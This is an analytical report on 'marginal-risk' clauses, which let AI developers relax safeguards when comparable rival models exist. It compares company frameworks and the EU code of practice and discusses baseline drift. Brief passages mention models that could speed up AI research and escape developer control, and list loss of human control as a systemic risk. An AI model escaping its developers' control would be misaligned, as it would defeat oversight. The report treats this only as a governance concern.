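# Relaxing AI safeguards when comparable models are already available

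## What marginal risk is and why it entered AI safety rules

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which are policies that specify the safeguards each dangerous capability calls for. Safeguards reduce the risk from a model. Examples are misuse filters, access limits, monitoring, and protection of the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, which a thief could copy and run). Some of these frameworks, and some laws and codes, let a developer do less when comparable models are already available elsewhere. Such a provision is a marginal-risk clause.

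Suppose a developer tests a new model and finds that it could guide an untrained person through building a biological weapon. The model has crossed a capability threshold, the level of dangerous capability at which the developer's framework requires stronger safeguards. Those safeguards will take months to build and will block some legitimate biologists. A rival already sells an equally capable model with weaker filters, and anyone the developer refuses can use that one instead. Whether the developer must still apply its full safeguards depends on their purpose. They seem to do little to keep dangerous help out of reach, but if the purpose is that no company should hand out such help, the rival's conduct changes nothing.

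### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the total probability and severity of harm, compared with no reference case. Marginal risk is the difference in risk between a world with a given model or decision and a stated baseline without it. The baseline is the state of the world against which the comparison runs. In its simplest form:

marginal risk = risk with the model − risk without the model, other things equal

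Both terms of the subtraction have to assume the same attackers, defences and other models. The subtraction also works for decisions about safeguards, where both worlds contain the model and differ only in how well its developer protects it.

Absolute and marginal risk can differ widely. Suppose the models already on sale create a 10% chance each year of an attack that would kill 10,000 people, or 1,000 expected deaths. A new model with weak safeguards raises the chance to 10.2%. The absolute risk is now 1,020 expected deaths a year, which almost anyone would call high, but the marginal risk is 0.2 percentage points, or 20 expected deaths. Measured against the tools available in 2023, the same model might add nine percentage points, because no other model would have offered the same help then.

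The units matter too. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a 2024 paper on setting such limits, recommends stating the increase as an amount of harm rather than as a percentage of the previous level, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. In the example above, a 2% increase sounds negligible even though it means twenty more deaths.

### If-then commitments

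Older safety-critical industries limit absolute risk, so an airline cannot justify exceeding its limit because another airline is more dangerous. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives two examples of such limits. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in ten thousand per plant-year is unacceptable.

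AI developers have no comparable record of accidents from which to derive such numbers, so they use capabilities as a stand-in for risk. The result is what Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, describes as a commitment of the form: if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if necessary to get them there. (Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 and is married to the president of Anthropic, one of the companies that adopted it.)

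His worked example starts from a "tripwire" that is crossed when a model can advise a malicious person well enough to give that person a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet both requirements should not deploy the model or even keep it. Neither the tripwire nor the requirements refer to other companies.

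The first frameworks followed this pattern. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The same paper dates the first company policy, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, to September of that year. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework came later in 2023 and allowed the company to deploy only models that scored "medium" or below for risk after mitigation.

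According to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's first policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor heading for imminent global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. Karnofsky likewise suggested that voluntary commitments could contain "escape clauses" for cases where someone outside the system was close to building more capable models. Both provisions were meant to avoid losing a race to a dangerous actor. A marginal-risk clause instead rests on the argument that comparably dangerous models are already available, so one company's restraint no longer removes the danger.

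The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, clarifies where that argument enters a framework in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). It separates the threshold at which a capability becomes worrying from the threshold at which the risk remaining after safeguards is low enough for deployment. A rival's product does not change what the new model can do, but it may change how much remaining risk a developer considers tolerable. The choice of baseline therefore matters mainly for the second threshold.

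### The debate on open-weight models

Marginal risk became prominent in AI policy through a different dispute, over the risks of open-weight models. Anyone can download the parameters of such a model, so its developer cannot enforce safeguards on it or withdraw it. In October 2023 a US executive order told the Commerce Department to report on the benefits and risks of these models. Researchers at the time disagreed sharply about whether open release helped people build bioweapons or run scams, and much of the disagreement arose because they did not state what they were comparing open models with. For instance, an open model might give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so might a web search.

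According to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a Columbia University workshop, a Stanford policy brief of December 2023 proposed judging open models by how much risk they add beyond that of closed models or older technology. Two months later, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned the proposal into a six-step method and applied it to two kinds of misuse, reaching opposite conclusions.

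| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Digitally altered sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Attackers, from lone hackers to state-sponsored groups, automate the hunt for flaws | Individuals and online groups target people they know or public figures |
| 2. Existing risk without open models | Attackers have long had automated tools for the job | Photoshop and face-swapping tools; one Telegram bot produced over 100,000 images |
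| 3. Existing defences | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws, defenders' use of the same tools | Platforms take down known images, but the software has spread widely |
| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | No known case of malicious users succeeding with open models | Users tune open models to depict specific people, with documented harm |
| 5. Ease of defending against the new risk | Defenders can use AI too, and know their own systems better | Models run on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread is not feasible; acting against tailored models and distribution is |
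| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in them | Models already released stay in use whatever protections later ones have |
| Marginal risk in early 2024 | Low | Considerable |

The low rating for software flaws was a judgement about the models of early 2024, and Kapoor and colleagues expected such assessments to change as capabilities and defences did. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found that six of the studies had incomplete analyses. Those studies were not enough on their own to show that open models increased the risk, though Kapoor and colleagues noted that this did not make them wrong.

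They were just as plain about the limits of their method. It offers no way to weigh marginal risks against marginal benefits, it misses dangers nobody has yet thought of, and they say it is not a complete framework for deciding whether to release a model. Marginal risk was later used to set safeguards, which is a more demanding use than theirs.

On 30 July 2024 the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA 2024) recommended that the government monitor open-weight models but not mandate restrictions on them. The agency counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from smaller models and from other technology such as search engines, and added by future open models to the risk from those already released. It included the last condition because nobody can recall weights once they are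 out. Public commenters as different as Meta, Mozilla and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security supported this general kind of comparison.

NTIA compared open models with other systems to avoid treating open models more harshly than systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits. It warned, however, that the existence of equally unsafe systems elsewhere does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model, and that both open and closed models need their risks managed. NTIA also conceded that its three tests were hard to apply. Most research examines models that have already been released, so evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might arrive too late to prevent its release.

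In January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific assessment by international experts, recorded a "high-level consensus" that the risks of greater openness should be evaluated in marginal terms. It defined marginal risk as how much an open release raises or lowers a risk compared with the alternatives people already have, whether closed models or other technologies.

Around the same time, developers began including the comparison in their own frameworks. Williams and colleagues counted thirteen published frameworks as of October 2025 and found that at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. The question had shifted from whether governments should single out open-weight models to how much a company should do to protect the public from its own product.

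### Measuring risk and accepting it

This history mixes two uses of marginal risk. Few people dispute the first, which is to measure how much risk a model adds. Williams and colleagues criticize comparisons with competitors but still call measuring marginal risk sensible in general. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context, so nobody can estimate their total probability well, but comparing the risk with and without the model can still be informative when both totals are uncertain.

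In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), for example, analysts first estimate every parameter of a harm scenario as it would run without language models, using historical frequencies, incident reports and experts in the field. They then estimate what the models add. The method fits less well where an AI system itself escapes human control, because no earlier version of that danger exists to serve as a baseline.

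Marginal risk is still rarely measured, despite agreement on the principle. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and proprietary models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it also remains unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

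The other use is to decide how much protection a model needs, as a marginal-risk clause does. This use also requires assuming that a small added risk is acceptable, however large the existing risk. In the numerical example, subtraction gives 20 additional expected deaths, but we cannot tell from that figure whether a company may add them or whether a total of 1,020 is tolerable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects the assumption but still recommends measuring a new model's added risk against standard tools such as internet search. It considers comparison with every other available model inappropriate because models without sufficient safeguards are already widespread and can cause significant harm.

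There is still a serious case for the premise. A capability threshold is only a proxy for risk, which depends partly on what else an attacker can get. A developer that applies the same burdensome safeguards whether or not they still prevent anything is arguably treating the proxy as the goal. The Frontier Model Forum adds that developers may be unable to sustain a standard fixed at one date if others proceed with weaker safeguards, and Karnofsky acknowledges that rules binding only the responsible companies could put them at a disadvantage in a high-stakes race. On this view, the developer in the opening case would give up time and customers without making anyone safer.

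Critics of the clauses raise two objections. The first is that a moving baseline, which includes the most capable models available at the time of each decision, makes absolute thresholds meaningless. If twenty releases each add 0.2 percentage points to the 10% in the example, the yearly chance of an attack reaches 14%, though no single increase looked large. This is baseline drift, in which absolute risk rises because each release is approved against a baseline that earlier releases have already raised. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of the same outcome, in which each model appears incrementally safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. Drift could occur even if twenty companies were all careful and measured risk accurately.

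The other objection is that the clauses let the laxest developer set the standard for all. Williams and colleagues describe how one company abandoning safety norms could lead the rest to lower their safeguards in quick succession to avoid a competitive disadvantage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* raised a version of this worry in 2024, before most of the clauses existed. It warned that if companies count the risk they expect from competitors' future systems, each may behave recklessly partly because it assumes the others will.

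## What developers' safety frameworks allow when a rival model exists

How far the two objections apply depends on how each clause is worded. One clause might let a company lower its safeguards to a rival's level whenever it likes, while another might require it to first prove its case, keep its safeguards above the rival's, and tell the public. Clauses can differ in what triggers them, what evidence the developer needs, how far its safeguards may then fall, and what it must disclose.

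In a survey for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London, Williams and colleagues found that six developers compare themselves with competitors: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The other seven frameworks in the survey came from Magic, Naver, G42, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia and Shanghai AI Lab. Anthropic's first policy had only its emergency provision, and the first frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had nothing similar. The six developers all adopted some form of the comparison between October 2024 and April 2025.

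Developers' safety frameworks account for rival models in different places. If a comparable model is already available, a lowering clause reduces the safeguards a developer must apply to a model that has crossed a capability threshold, but leaves the threshold itself unchanged. A comparative threshold makes the comparison part of the threshold's definition, so a model counts as dangerous only if it adds something to what people can already get.

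The table below applies the four questions to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). For the other developers, it uses the wording Williams and colleagues recorded in October 2025, which Meta, Microsoft and Amazon may have changed since. The last three rows show comparative thresholds.

| Developer | Trigger | Evidence | How far safeguards may fall | Disclosure |
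|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | An "extreme emergency" | None specified | No floor | Consultation with governments |
| Anthropic, from October 2024 (versions 2.0 to 2.2) | Another developer passes a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | None specified | No floor | Acknowledge the overall risk; press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Rigorous confirmation, and a finding that total risk does not rise meaningfully | To just above the rival's level | Public acknowledgement and supporting information |
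| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Public models are as capable and less protected | The company's own assessment | Security: to the level of similar models. Misuse safeguards: as long as the added risk stays acceptable | None tied to the comparison |
| Meta, February 2025 | The harm would occur without this model | Method unclear | The critical threshold does not apply | No lowering to announce |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | The model adds little to current tools, including open-weight models | Capability tests and a wider risk assessment | The model may fall below the threshold | No lowering to announce |
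| Amazon, February 2025 | The model gives no material help beyond public research and existing tools | None specified | The threshold does not apply | No lowering to announce |

### Clauses that lower a requirement

OpenAI's framework has the most detailed clause on lowering safeguards. It distinguishes High capability, which significantly increases an existing danger, from Critical capability, which creates an unprecedented one. A model with High capability needs safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development. Both levels concern disasters that would kill or badly injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI announced this version of the framework in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), where it promised stronger requirements for containing such risks. The same version introduced a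 section headed "Marginal risk".

The trigger is met when another developer has built or released a High or Critical model without safeguards comparable to those OpenAI has committed to. As written, an unreleased model counts, but OpenAI would then struggle to meet the condition on total risk, because people it refused could not switch to that model.

OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, but it describes no method for doing so. Williams and colleagues point out that none of the companies explains how it would assess a competitor's model, and people disagree about whether anyone outside the rival company could confirm this. Once satisfied, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires, but only in the capability area concerned, so a rival's poor protection against biological misuse does not allow it to relax its safeguards against cyberattacks. Three further conditions apply.

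1. OpenAI must judge that the change does not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm. The overall risk already includes whatever the rival has added, so the baseline moves. OpenAI attaches no number to "meaningfully". In the earlier example, where weak safeguards raised the yearly chance of an attack from 10% to 10.2%, a reader could not tell from the framework whether the condition was met.

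2. It must publicly acknowledge that it is making the adjustment. This is the condition that an outsider can check most easily, since the acknowledgement either exists or does not.

3. It must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim. OpenAI gives the avoidance of a race to the bottom as the reason.

The third condition addresses the worry about the laxest developer, but how much protection it guarantees depends on the rival. If the rival's filters stop 60% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could let its own rate fall from 99% to a little over 60%. If the rival has released an open-weight model, whose users can remove any filter, almost any protection would count as better. The framework also doesn't commit OpenAI to restoring its safeguards if the rival strengthens its filters or withdraws its model, even though the reason for the adjustment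 would then be gone.

OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using this clause. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, judges whether the safeguards for each release are sufficient and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. The group considers four things, including the baseline risk from other companies' deployments, which it estimates by reviewing those models and any public evidence about their safeguards. It could therefore accept somewhat weaker protection because competitors have already raised the risk, and none of the three conditions would apply. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, including any context that was decisive, though it may redact or summarize what it publishes. Outsiders judging how OpenAI treats rival models therefore need to see that reasoning as well as any formal acknowledgement.

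Anthropic's clause changed more than any other developer's. The 2023 emergency provision applied only if AI itself would help defend against a reckless actor, so a competitor with poor filters could hardly have triggered it. The October 2024 wording, which Anthropic kept through version 2.2 in May 2025 and replaced in February 2026, did not require an emergency. It applied if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards because, in its words, "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small".

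Anthropic's clause was less demanding than OpenAI's. Anthropic could act on a forecast about a rival, whereas OpenAI has to confirm what a rival has already done. Anthropic assumed that its own contribution to the risk would be small, while OpenAI has to assess its contribution each time. Anthropic also set no minimum level for its safeguards, so the wording would have let them become less protective than the rival's.

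Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and to invest significantly in persuading the US government to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. No other developer's clause treats the overall risk as a problem that remains after safeguards are relaxed. But lobbying does not guarantee regulation, and the risk would have stayed high in the meantime.

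Google DeepMind's framework compares its models with others in several passages. For misuse, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, the company must decide whether the risk left after safeguards is acceptable. It may consider the capabilities and safeguards of other public models, among other factors. Google DeepMind reasons that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. The company does not fix its misuse safeguards in advance, so the comparison lowers the level of safeguards it considers sufficient without breaching any stated minimum. In this respect, the approach is more like the review by OpenAI's advisory group than OpenAI's marginal-risk clause.

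Google handles the protection of model weights differently, recommending a security level for each capability threshold. It may judge a lower level adequate, for instance if it matches what other developers apply to similar models. It may also adjust the recommendation when its model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. The argument for relaxing security is stronger than the one about filters, because a thief has little reason to break into Google for something that is easier to steal elsewhere or free to download. But matching other developers is a weaker requirement than OpenAI's, since OpenAI has to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

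Some of Google's thresholds concern models that could speed up or automate AI research, which might make AI systems harder to control. The factors Google lists for judging deployment safeguards on these models do not include what other companies have released. This omission makes sense because the case for lowering safeguards is that a blocked user can switch to another model, which does not address the risk of a model escaping its developer's control. OpenAI's clause has no such exclusion and covers every category the company tracks, including AI self-improvement, where the argument about switching is weakest. Google is not fully consistent, since its option of matching other developers' security does extend to these models.

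Google's language about the rest of the industry has softened. In February 2025 it wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. According to Williams and colleagues, it removed that line in September of that year. Google still writes that its security recommendations have "limited social utility" unless the entire field applies them. For a model that could fully automate the work of any of its AI research teams, it recommends the highest security level in the framework and adds that the field as a whole must take this on. This can be read either as a plea for coordination or as notice that Google will not bear the burden alone.

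### Thresholds with the comparison built in

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon consider other tools earlier, when deciding whether a model is dangerous enough to cross a threshold.

Meta's test sets the highest bar for showing that a model is dangerous. Its thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, a specified route to catastrophe. A model reaches the critical threshold only if the scenario would not occur "without this particular model". Microsoft considers how much capability a model adds to currently available tools and information, expressly including open-weight models. This is one consideration in a wider assessment, so a small addition does not decide the outcome by itself. Amazon asks whether a model gives "material uplift", or substantial extra help, beyond other publicly available research and existing tools. Its only example of such a tool is internet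 search. A rival model changes Amazon's baseline only if "existing tools" includes other AI models, and Williams and colleagues say only that it might.

It makes sense to include a comparison in a threshold, because a threshold without one would catch a great deal of harmless information, such as the contents of a chemistry textbook. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also make comparisons, but they use fixed baselines, so a competitor's release cannot bring a model back under the threshold. OpenAI rates a model High for biological risk if it gives novices meaningful help compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind measures added harm from misuse against a world without generative AI. OpenAI credits Meta's framework as a partial source for its criteria on which capabilities to track. One criterion is that the danger must be new, which OpenAI defines relative to the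 tools of 2021, excluding frontier AI from the comparison.

However, OpenAI does not use the fixed baseline throughout its framework. It rates a model High for cyber risk if the model removes "existing bottlenecks" to large-scale attacks, but gives no date for "existing". If a rival's model had already removed those bottlenecks, someone could argue that a second model removes nothing. The Critical level avoids this problem because OpenAI defines it by what the model can do on its own, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems.

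A threshold that compares a model with what is already available can loosen without anyone deciding to loosen it, because the baseline moves. Suppose a model scores 80 on a test of help with biological weapons, and the best tools available to the public score 40. The model adds 40 points, which the developer considers above its threshold. Six months later, a competitor has released a model that scores 78. A new model that scores 80 now adds only two points and falls below the threshold, even though it is as dangerous as the first model and the published threshold has not changed.

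Relaxing safeguards through a comparative threshold is also hard to see from outside. When a developer uses a lowering clause, readers can compare the written requirement with the model that does not meet it. Under a comparative threshold, the requirement never arises. The developer reports that its model did not reach the threshold, and readers cannot tell whether the model was incapable of causing the harm or merely no worse than something already on the market. A developer could fix much of this by publishing two results, one comparing its model with those currently available and one comparing it with those available on a fixed date.

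Meta's wording also raises a problem familiar from legal cases with several wrongdoers. Suppose two companies release equally dangerous models in the same week. Either model would enable the catastrophe without the other, so neither is uniquely enabling, though together they created the danger. Williams and colleagues, discussing the liability of AI companies, draw an analogy to a worker who spent a career in five asbestos mines, where exposure in any two would have caused the fatal disease. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Some courts nevertheless hold all the owners liable, because the usual test of whether the harm would have happened without a particular defendant gives an absurd result when several defendants are each sufficient to cause it.

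### One model under OpenAI's and Meta's rules

The developer in this report's opening example has a new model that can guide an untrained person through building a biological weapon. Full safeguards would stop 99% of dangerous requests. A rival sells an equally capable model whose filters stop only 20%, and nearly everyone the developer turned away would get the same help from the rival.

Under OpenAI's rules, the model is High regardless of what the rival has done, because the baseline is the tools available in 2021. The developer confirms that the rival's model is also High and poorly protected. It finds that weakening its own filters would barely change the total risk, since the people it blocks get help elsewhere. It may then weaken its filters to any level above the rival's 20%, provided that it announces the change and gives evidence that its safeguards are still stronger than the rival's.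 The public record shows a High model with reduced safeguards.

Meta's test is whether the attack would occur without this model. It would, because the rival's model is on sale. The developer's model therefore stays below the critical threshold, so the developer has no requirement to lower and no adjustment to announce. The developer may still choose to protect the model. But according to Williams and colleagues, Meta weighs benefits as well as risks when deciding how to release models below that threshold, which tends to favour a more open release.

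So far both sets of rules allow lighter safeguards, and they differ mainly in what they put on the record. They would reach opposite verdicts if the rival's model were obscure and awkward to use while the developer had hundreds of millions of customers. A few determined attackers would find the rival's model, but many others would not bother. Weak safeguards on the popular model might then raise the yearly chance of an attack from 10% to 19%. OpenAI's condition on total risk would fail, and the full safeguards would stay. Meta's test would still allow lighter safeguards, because the scenario would occur without the model, and the test does not measure how much more often it would occur with it.

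The two sets of rules agree in other variations. If the rival's safeguards are as strong as those the developer planned, OpenAI's clause does not apply. Under Meta's test, the new model would probably be uniquely enabling, because an attacker cannot get the help from a model that reliably refuses to give it. This assumes that Meta's assessors consider the rival's safeguards as well as its capabilities, which the wording implies but does not state. If the rival has built its model but not released it, the developer must again follow the stricter treatment under both sets of rules.

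In a last variation, the rival withdraws its model a year later. No written rule requires OpenAI to restore its safeguards. Under Meta's test, the developer's model could be classified as critical at the next assessment, a year after release, even though the model had not changed. If the developer had published the weights in the meantime, it could not recall them after the stricter classification.

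### What changed in 2026

When Google DeepMind revised its framework on 17 April 2026, it kept its comparisons with other models. It also added tracked capability levels, which mark risks of significant but not severe harm, and it applies comparisons with other public models at these lower levels too. The new version recommends stronger security for models that cross the misuse thresholds, with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a GovAI staff member, welcomes both changes. But Google can still settle for matching other developers' security, so the stronger recommendation could have no effect if their security is lax.

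Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) introduced its conditions for accepting a model above a threshold with "for example", which left room for other grounds. The 2026 version drops those words, so the conditions now read as requirements. They still depend on Google's own judgement of what is acceptable, and the GovAI reviewer complains that the framework does not specify who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

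OpenAI's clause seems to have remained in place at least into the autumn. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* used the framework to classify Astra as the company's first model with Critical cyber capability.

In the weeks before, OpenAI acted more strictly than the marginal-risk clause would require in some circumstances. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused part of its training for two weeks and added monitoring that used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. OpenAI attributed these steps to Astra's abilities and to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and did not mention what competitors had built. This is some evidence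 that OpenAI will accept substantial delays and extra computing use because of its own model, but poor evidence of how it would use the clause, which was not at issue.

The wording may change, because OpenAI promised in the same announcement to revise the Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was also working in late September on a framework to codify its safety practices during training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, lists the company's safeguards by stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring in internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release.

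OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026, may limit the clause more than any of these. OpenAI wrote it to meet its obligations under laws such as California's and under the EU code. It applies to smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, including a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. If the risk remaining after safeguards is unacceptable, OpenAI does not deploy the model until further measures have reduced that risk sufficiently. The rules for accepting risk contain no exception for when a rival's model is just as dangerous. They also commit OpenAI to documenting why it considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification, which could include a rival withdrawing its model. The tier for biological risk keeps the 2021 baseline.

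On a strict reading, a model released with lighter safeguards under the marginal-risk clause would still have to pass this second test, regardless of what the rival had done. That reading is uncertain because OpenAI gives no figure for an acceptable level of risk. It also lists market analyses and insights from other deployed models among the sources for its risk assessments, so competitors' products could still affect the result.

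## What the EU code and US state laws allow

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is based on laws and codes that OpenAI cannot change by itself. Some of these rules also let a developer cite other models or other sources of information, but most of them allow less than the companies' own clauses do. In the EU, a developer may have less checking and reporting to do if a comparable model exists, and may not have to secure a model that is weaker than an open-weight one. New York's law, and probably California's, makes allowance only for information that people can already get without AI.

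### The code and the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. Under Article 55, developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. According to the European Commission, a model is presumed capable enough to qualify if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The think tank interface estimated in July 2025 that this threshold would cover about 33 models, more than the code was meant to cover.

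The Act defines the relevant capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the baseline moves as models improve. On a literal reading, a model could leave the category because newer models had overtaken it, even though it was no less dangerous. The fixed computing threshold makes this less likely.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published on 10 July 2025, describes how developers can meet these duties. Its Safety and Security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, is the only chapter about models with systemic risk. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, describes the code as voluntary and lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

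The Act still binds companies that do not sign the code. They must show compliance by other means, such as an analysis of the gaps between their measures and the code's, and the European Commission warns that they may receive more requests for information and access. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the code, though following it is not conclusive proof of compliance with the Act. Signatories may withdraw at any time.

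Under the chapter's central rule, a signatory may develop, sell or use a model only if the systemic risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable. This is a test of absolute risk, with no exception for a model that is no more dangerous than a rival's. The signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, but they must normally include measurable tiers based on capabilities, and the signatory must leave a safety margin.

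### Safe reference models and similarly safe models

The chapter lets a signatory do less work on a model that closely resembles one whose risks count as acceptable. The signatory must make this comparison separately for each systemic risk, and must always consider four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control.

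The signatory begins by choosing a safe reference model, which must meet three conditions.

1. The model has been through the chapter's full risk assessment, its developer has found the risks acceptable, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has received a report on it. A model that was on the market before the chapter's publication can skip all of this.

2. The signatory has "sufficient visibility" into the model's design, capabilities, behaviour and safeguards.

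3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

The allowance for older models is generous. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu on the day of publication, the chairs who led the drafting gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market. All three could therefore serve as reference models without having passed the chapter's assessment, as long as nothing else suggested their risks were unacceptable. The allowance also sets a nearly fixed baseline, because no model released later can qualify for it.

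The signatory then has to show that its new model is similarly safe or safer. This involves three further tests.

1. The signatory foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.

2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on every relevant benchmark (a standard test of capability), apart from a negligible margin of error. The signatory may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.

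3. The signatory knows of no difference between the models, including in their safeguards, that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk. It must also have no other reason to expect one.

The signatory must allow a safety margin wide enough to cover gaps in knowledge and errors in measurement. It must also compare a single version of each model, so it cannot use strong filters on one version to justify another version that lacks them.

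The test on differences distinguishes this rule from a marginal-risk clause like OpenAI's. If a developer removed most of the new model's filters, it would know of a difference likely to raise the risk, so the model would fail the test. The rule allows less scrutiny of a similarly safe model, but it does not allow weaker protection.

| Duty | Most models with systemic risk | Similarly safe or safer models |
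|---|---|---|
| Evaluation by independent outsiders | Required, unless the developer searches early and finds nobody qualified | Not required for the risk concerned |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Required, including access to a version with the fewest safeguards | Not required for the risk concerned |
| Regular updates to the AI Office | At least every six months for a developer's most capable models, with some exceptions | Not required if the model qualifies for every systemic risk identified |
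| Public summary of the report on the model | Required where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | Not required |
| Public summary of the safety framework | Required where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | Not required if all the developer's models qualify |

The developer must still apply appropriate safeguards, secure the weights and report serious incidents. It must also still send the AI Office a report before release, with a justification of how both models meet their conditions, and update the report if something undermines its case that the risks are acceptable.

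However, the public may not see the justification or a summary of the report. Unlike OpenAI's clause, the EU rule requires a developer to explain itself only to the regulator. Telling only the regulator is less worrying than reducing safeguards in secret, but outsiders cannot tell whether the comparison is weak if it is not published.

The EU rule has stricter follow-up requirements than OpenAI's clause. If new evidence shows that the reference model's risks are unacceptable, it no longer qualifies as a reference model. The signatory then has six months to find another suitable one or complete all the work it skipped. OpenAI's clause sets no such deadline.

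A chain of comparisons could still produce baseline drift. Suppose an assessed model scores 70 on a test of help with biological weapons, and its developer treats a successor that scores 71 as similarly safe. If that successor could serve as the reference for a model that scores 72, and so on, ten steps would raise the score to 80 without an outside evaluation. The chapter seems to prevent this by requiring later reference models to have completed the full assessment, parts of which a similarly safe model may have skipped. But Samwald and colleagues do not explicitly forbid such chains, so the AI Office would have to insist on this reading.

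### Why the rule favours a developer's own models

Because a developer knows its own models far better than a competitor's, the chapter presumes that a signatory has enough visibility into any model it built. It presumes the same of another company's model only if the signatory has all the information needed for the full assessment, including the weights, and few companies would give a competitor that much.

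The chapter does not make the presumption the only route, so a signatory could try to show sufficient visibility with less information. It would then need a wider safety margin. Published test results might not help much, since GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that differences in methods, baselines and reporting formats make developers' biological risk evaluations difficult to compare.

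The rule applies most naturally within one company's range of models. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that trains three sizes of model at once: Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the developer shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has few specific tasks left for them. The rule is easiest to justify here, because full outside testing of the two smaller models would take up the time of scarce evaluators and probably reveal little.

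An open-weight model is the most plausible reference model from another company, because anyone can download its weights. But a signatory might still lack details of how the developer trained it, and the model would need to have either passed the full assessment or been on the market before the chapter was published.

### The open-weight exemption

Commitment 6 of the chapter, which covers security, instead exempts any model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The exemption applies even if that open-weight model has not passed an assessment or its risks are unacceptable.

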